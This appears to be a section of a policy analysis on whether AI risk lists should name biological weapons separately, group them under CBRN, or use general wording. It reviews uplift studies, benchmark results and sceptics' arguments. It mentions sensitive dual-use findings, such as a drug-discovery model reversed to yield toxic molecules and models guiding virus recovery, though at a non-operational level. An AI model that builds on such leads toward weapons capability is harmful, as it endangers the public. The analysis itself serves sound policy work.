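The five documents give little explanation for how they classify biology. Any full case for one choice or another therefore has to be reconstructed from what researchers have written about AI and weapons, usually without a government risk list in mind. The exception is the case that biology gets too much attention, which sceptics have set out themselves.

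### The case for a separate entry

The argument for giving biology its own entry has three premises: some biological agents spread by themselves, biology has its own specialised AI models, and governments can control biological weapons at points that do not exist for other weapons.

The most familiar argument for listing biology separately is that some biological agents are contagious. Sandbrink wrote in 2023 that the risks from biological agents may exceed those from chemical ones for this reason. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, describes AI-enabled bioweapons as a "qualitatively different threat class", partly because they replicate themselves. Unlike a nerve agent, a contagious virus can spread from person to person and kill people who were never near the attack. But anthrax almost never passes between people, and toxins such as ricin, which also count as biological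 weapons, cannot multiply. Contagion is therefore a good reason to single out pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but a weaker reason for an entry that covers every biological weapon.

The premise about specialised models rests on Sandbrink's distinction between language models, which may lower barriers, and biological design tools, which may raise the ceiling of harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 people could make a certain kind of weapon, and that the worst attack any of them could carry out would kill 1,000 people. A chatbot might raise the number of people able to make the weapon to 300. A design tool might leave that number at 100 but raise the death toll of the worst attack to 5,000. With both, 300 people could each kill 5,000. A developer who tests only whether novices get further with a model's help would miss the design tool's effect.

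SecureBio applied this reasoning to a government framework when it asked NIST to make sure its AI Risk Management Framework discusses biosecurity risks from both foundation models and biological design tools. Researchers have also begun to assess the tools separately. *BioTIER* (2026) describes an index by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, that rates biological AI tools on their capabilities, misuse potential, accessibility and maturity.

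However, chemistry has design models too. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), a Japanese-language article, describes how researchers reversed the goal of a drug-discovery model and obtained 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. The US AI Safety Institute grouped chemistry and biology together when it asked for comments on "chem-bio" models, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) replied to that request. Specialised models therefore distinguish biology from nuclear weapons more clearly than from chemical weapons.

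Sandbrink also expected his distinction between language models and design tools to blur. He thought language models trained further on biological data could become the most powerful design tools, and that design tools could help less skilled people if the designs worked without laboratory testing. A risk-list entry that names particular types of model could therefore go out of date.

The premise about control points is the weakest of the three. Sandbrink favours mandatory screening of DNA orders, but such a rule would bind DNA suppliers regardless of how an AI risk list classifies biology. Nuclear weapons also have a control point, fissile material (uranium or plutonium), so this premise would equally support a separate entry for them.

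Critics can object that a separate entry exaggerates a contested risk. Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution?*, a study of AI and weapons of mass destruction funded by a US defence agency, warn that the focus on AI and biology may leave other dangers underexplored. They note that several nuclear-armed states are already testing or using AI in early warning and targeting. Their concern is unequal attention, though, and a list with an entry for each type of weapon would largely address it.

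A separate entry might also encourage people to attempt biological misuse. Sandbrink suggested that if AI assistants make laboratory work seem more achievable, more people may try it, which raises the chance that one of them succeeds. His point was about the assistants, and applying it to official documents is an inference. An appendix to a code of practice probably has little effect on would-be attackers compared with news coverage. Drafters who worry about this can describe the ability they want tested without suggesting that it makes an attack easy.

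### The case for grouping biology in CBRN

Governments already organise work around the CBRN category, or something close to it. Emergency services train CBRN teams, and the UN's Resolution 1540 covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons together. *Generative AI and WMD Nonproliferation* (Bajema 2024), a guide for diplomats, also treats weapons of mass destruction as a single policy field. When a company reports a CBRN risk, officials know the term and have staff to deal with the risk.

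The treaties give only limited support to this argument for listing biology inside CBRN. Biological and chemical weapons each have their own convention, and only the chemical one has an international inspectorate. Nuclear weapons come under other treaties. An official checking whether a country has broken the rules must therefore consider each type of weapon separately.

A better argument for grouping is that assessors can ask the same question about each weapon: who could now do something they could not do before, and at which stage? Bajema and Zarka did this by dividing the development of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons into research, acquisition, production, weaponisation and delivery, and putting about 150 questions to specialists.

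Asking the same questions about every CBRN field makes comparison easier and can protect neglected fields. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chemical risk evaluations have received less attention than biological ones. A developer that must assess all of CBRN has at least some reason to give chemical risks more attention.

But the answers differ, even when the questions are the same. The table condenses what Bajema and Zarka found.

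| Weapon | Where AI may help most | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Simulation, and more efficient manufacturing of parts | Obtaining and processing fissile material |
| Biological | Early research and design | Practical skill, and keeping living organisms effective |
| Chemical | Predicting toxicity and planning synthesis | Obtaining ingredients in quantity and handling them safely |

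A single rating for all four CBRN fields can hide a rise in one, as the averaging example under the EU Code showed. A warning that groups them can also be uninformative. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reports that Anthropic's stated reasons for applying stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 included improvements in "CBRN-related knowledge". That phrase alone does not show which of the four fields had improved.

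A list can keep CBRN as a heading and still require a separate rating for each field. This is feasible at least for biology and chemistry, because *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assesses the two separately. The paper also groups users by skill and defines novices as people with less than undergraduate knowledge of biology and only basic facilities at home.

### The case for a general phrase

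A phrase such as "severe risks" needs no revision when a new kind of model appears. It is also easier to agree on, because nobody has to decide which dangers matter most.

*Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025), a report from the peace research institute SIPRI, surveyed a small group of experts on how much various misuses of AI concerned them. Fourteen of 15 gave the highest score to political misuse, but only one of 14 gave it to physical attacks. If those experts had drafted a short list of priorities, they might have left biological weapons off it.

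The SIPRI researchers favour "responsible innovation", a way of looking for harms early in research, and describe it as "technology- and risk-agnostic". Developers can apply it to any AI system without knowing in advance what dangers they will find. The researchers recommend it as a working method and do not discuss how specific a risk list should be.

The durability argument is also weaker than it seems, because the harm that governments want to prevent changes more slowly than the technology. The Biological Weapons Convention dates from 1972, and its title is still clear. Drafters who want lasting wording have good reason to avoid naming chatbots or design tools, but much less reason to avoid naming biological weapons.

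The main drawback of a general phrase is that it lets developers choose what they test. Small and medium-sized firms told Boulanin and colleagues that dual-use concerns were rarely a top priority, and that they felt much less able to deal with them than the large AI companies. The researchers conclude that self-governance will not be enough, and call for minimum standards across the AI community. Drafters can combine the two approaches, as the EU Code does, by writing a general duty and adding a short list of dangers that no developer may skip.

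### The sceptics' case against prominence

The fullest sceptical argument is *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, which Aidan Peppin of the AI company Cohere and twelve colleagues published in December 2024. They asked whether the usual accounts of how AI could lead to a biological attack were sound and whether anyone had tested them properly.

Peppin and colleagues found four studies on language models. One involved about a dozen students and had no comparison with the internet. The RAND and OpenAI studies did have one, and neither found a statistically significant difference. In the fourth, Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but gave too little detail for readers to judge the result. Peppin and colleagues wrote that every study with an internet comparison had found a non-significant increase. This is a slight overstatement, because their own table marks the significance of Anthropic's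 result as unclear.

Their broader point is that information is only one part of a "biorisk chain", which runs from a harmful intention to a design, a living agent and its release. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of making a workable plan, 20% of obtaining the materials, 10% of succeeding in the laboratory and 20% of releasing the agent effectively. If each chance assumes success at the stage before, the overall chance is:

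0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002, or 0.2%

A perfect planning assistant raises the first figure to 100% but the overall chance to only 0.4%, which supports the sceptics because an attack remains unlikely. But if the assistant also raises the chance of success in the laboratory from 10% to 20%, the overall chance becomes 0.8%, four times the original. Modest help at several stages can therefore matter more than a lot of help at one. These figures are invented, and Peppin and colleagues found no study that had linked access to information with the later stages.

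They were also sceptical about biological design tools. They noted that AlphaFold's predicted structures were less useful to drug researchers than experimental ones, that good biological data are scarce, and that only skilled users could do much with a design. They claimed that the tools do not overcome existing barriers of skill and resources, but supported this with a table from a 2018 report, which predates the tools of 2024. Researchers have since used AI to design working viral genomes, so this part of the case is now weaker.

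Peppin and colleagues concluded that biological harm from AI was "a future risk rather than an immediate threat". They wrote that dismissing the possibility would be irresponsible, and they did not ask governments to stop naming it. They also recommended giving more attention to models built for biology and less to general-purpose models as a whole. A government that followed this advice would make its risk list more specific.

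Later critics put more weight on motive and practical skill. Bajema and Zarka argue that much of the literature confuses what AI lets people do with what they want to do. Most non-state attackers have used methods they already knew, and conventional weapons are easier to obtain and control. The specialists in their survey broadly saw AI as "an accelerator, not an equaliser", meaning that it most helps people who already have expertise and resources. The survey responses are informed opinions, not measurements, and most respondents came from the United States and allied countries.

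Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, said that producing a deadly agent takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus (Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, May 2026). In September 2026, Drew Endy of Stanford judged the net effect of current chatbots on biological risk to be relatively limited, but thought models designed for biological research could change this, according to enikos.gr's Greek summary of a *New York Times* analysis. His view is close to that of Peppin and colleagues.

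### How biosecurity researchers answer

Researchers who take the danger more seriously dispute how much protection the need for practical skill provides. Sandbrink divides tacit knowledge into several kinds. AI advice may do little for muscle memory, such as how to handle a pipette, but it could supply small, unwritten adjustments to a method or bring together knowledge from several specialities. He gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose lead scientist had relevant laboratory protocols but could not make them work.

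Brent and McKelvey went further in 2025 and reported that current models could guide users through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites their work alongside systems that use smart glasses and robots to assist people in the laboratory. It stresses that none of this research demonstrates a complete path to a weapon, and concludes that the practical barriers still hold but are eroding, so governments should keep checking them. This seems a fair reading of the evidence, and it means that the sceptics' reassurance is only temporary.

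Test results give both sides some support. On SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about laboratory problems, leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took. Hindustan Times reported that novices with language models scored 28%, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own. If the novices used comparable models, they failed to make use of much of the models' capability, which fits the difficulties novices had in the 2025 laboratory trial.

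In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio answers the older objection that chatbots only repeat what is already online. He says receiving a complete answer is starkly different from "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". His claim is plausible for planning and other work on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports a 2026 study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on such tasks as novices with only the internet.

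Another objection is that materials and equipment are the real obstacle. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a test of hazardous knowledge, replies that automation and outsourcing may reduce those obstacles, and that some knowledge helps people get round them. Knowledge of a more dangerous agent could also increase the expected damage even if the obstacles stay the same.

The *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, notes that developers and governments keep important findings about attackers and biological tests confidential to prevent misuse. Weak public evidence may therefore understate what officials know, but outsiders cannot check whether it does. Ho and Berg concluded in June 2025 that existing tests did not fully refute the most sceptical positions.

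Reported cases have not settled the argument either. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases of possible biological misuse of its models. The virologist Marc Eloit saw nothing in them that required AI, but thought AI made the methods accessible to more people. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar, said it was impossible to tell whether the work was connected to a state weapons programme. Wain-Hobson relays both views in *Anthropic Park 2*, a newsletter that campaigns against risky virology, and complains that academics played down the cases while security specialists took them more seriously.

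The SIPRI report describes a different division, in which AI researchers worry most and biosecurity experts point to intent and cost. Neither account supports treating biosecurity experts as a group with one opinion. A risk list would be misleading if it presented any one view of the size of the danger as expert consensus.

A government can name biology in a list before any of this is resolved. It needs less evidence to require a test for a danger than to ban the release of a model, because an unnecessary test does less harm than an unnecessary ban. The sceptics' strongest arguments are about how much money and attention the subject should receive and how well researchers design the tests.

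### Two invented cases

In one case, a user with no laboratory training asks a company's general-purpose chatbot why an experiment with a dangerous virus keeps failing, and the chatbot's advice gets the user past several early steps. In the other, an experienced virologist downloads a protein-design model that a university team has made public and uses it to alter a viral protein so that people's existing immunity protects them less well.

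The table shows how these cases would be listed under five invented rules. The last one reconstructs how Peppin and colleagues' recommendations might look as a rule.

| Rule | Chatbot and novice | Design model and virologist |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, narrow: "Test whether general-purpose models help non-experts make biological weapons." | Caught | Missed |
| Separate, broad: "Test whether any AI model helps anyone make a biological weapon, or a more harmful one." | Caught | Caught |
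| Grouped: "Assess whether general-purpose models significantly lower barriers to CBRN weapons." | Caught if the help is significant and a combined rating does not hide it | Missed |
| General: "Identify and limit severe risks." | Depends on the developer | Depends on the developer |
| Sceptical: "Assess how models built for biology affect each stage of an attack." | Missed | Caught |

The two separate rules name biology equally clearly but give different results for the virologist. The narrow rule fails because it covers the wrong kinds of model and user. If a drafter broadened the CBRN rule in the same way, it would also cover both cases.

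The general rule would probably work better for the chatbot than for the design model, because large AI companies already test for biological misuse, while the university team might never have considered it. The sceptical rule has the opposite weakness to the narrow separate rule, since it directs attention to the design model and away from the chatbot. An assessor might still decide that the design model adds little, because the virologist has to make the altered virus and test whether it works.

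The broad separate rule covers the most but is also the most burdensome, because it would apply to more than a thousand biological tools, many of them harmless. A regulator could limit the burden by sorting the tools first, as the RAND index does, and requiring full tests only for those with serious potential for misuse.

Listing biological and chemical weapons together has an advantage if an expert designs a toxin instead of a viral protein. A toxin is a poisonous chemical that a living organism produces, and some toxins fall under both the biological and the chemical weapons conventions. If a list names only biological weapons, a developer could dispute whether a synthetic toxin counts. A CBRN entry, or one for chemical and biological weapons together, would cover the toxin either way.
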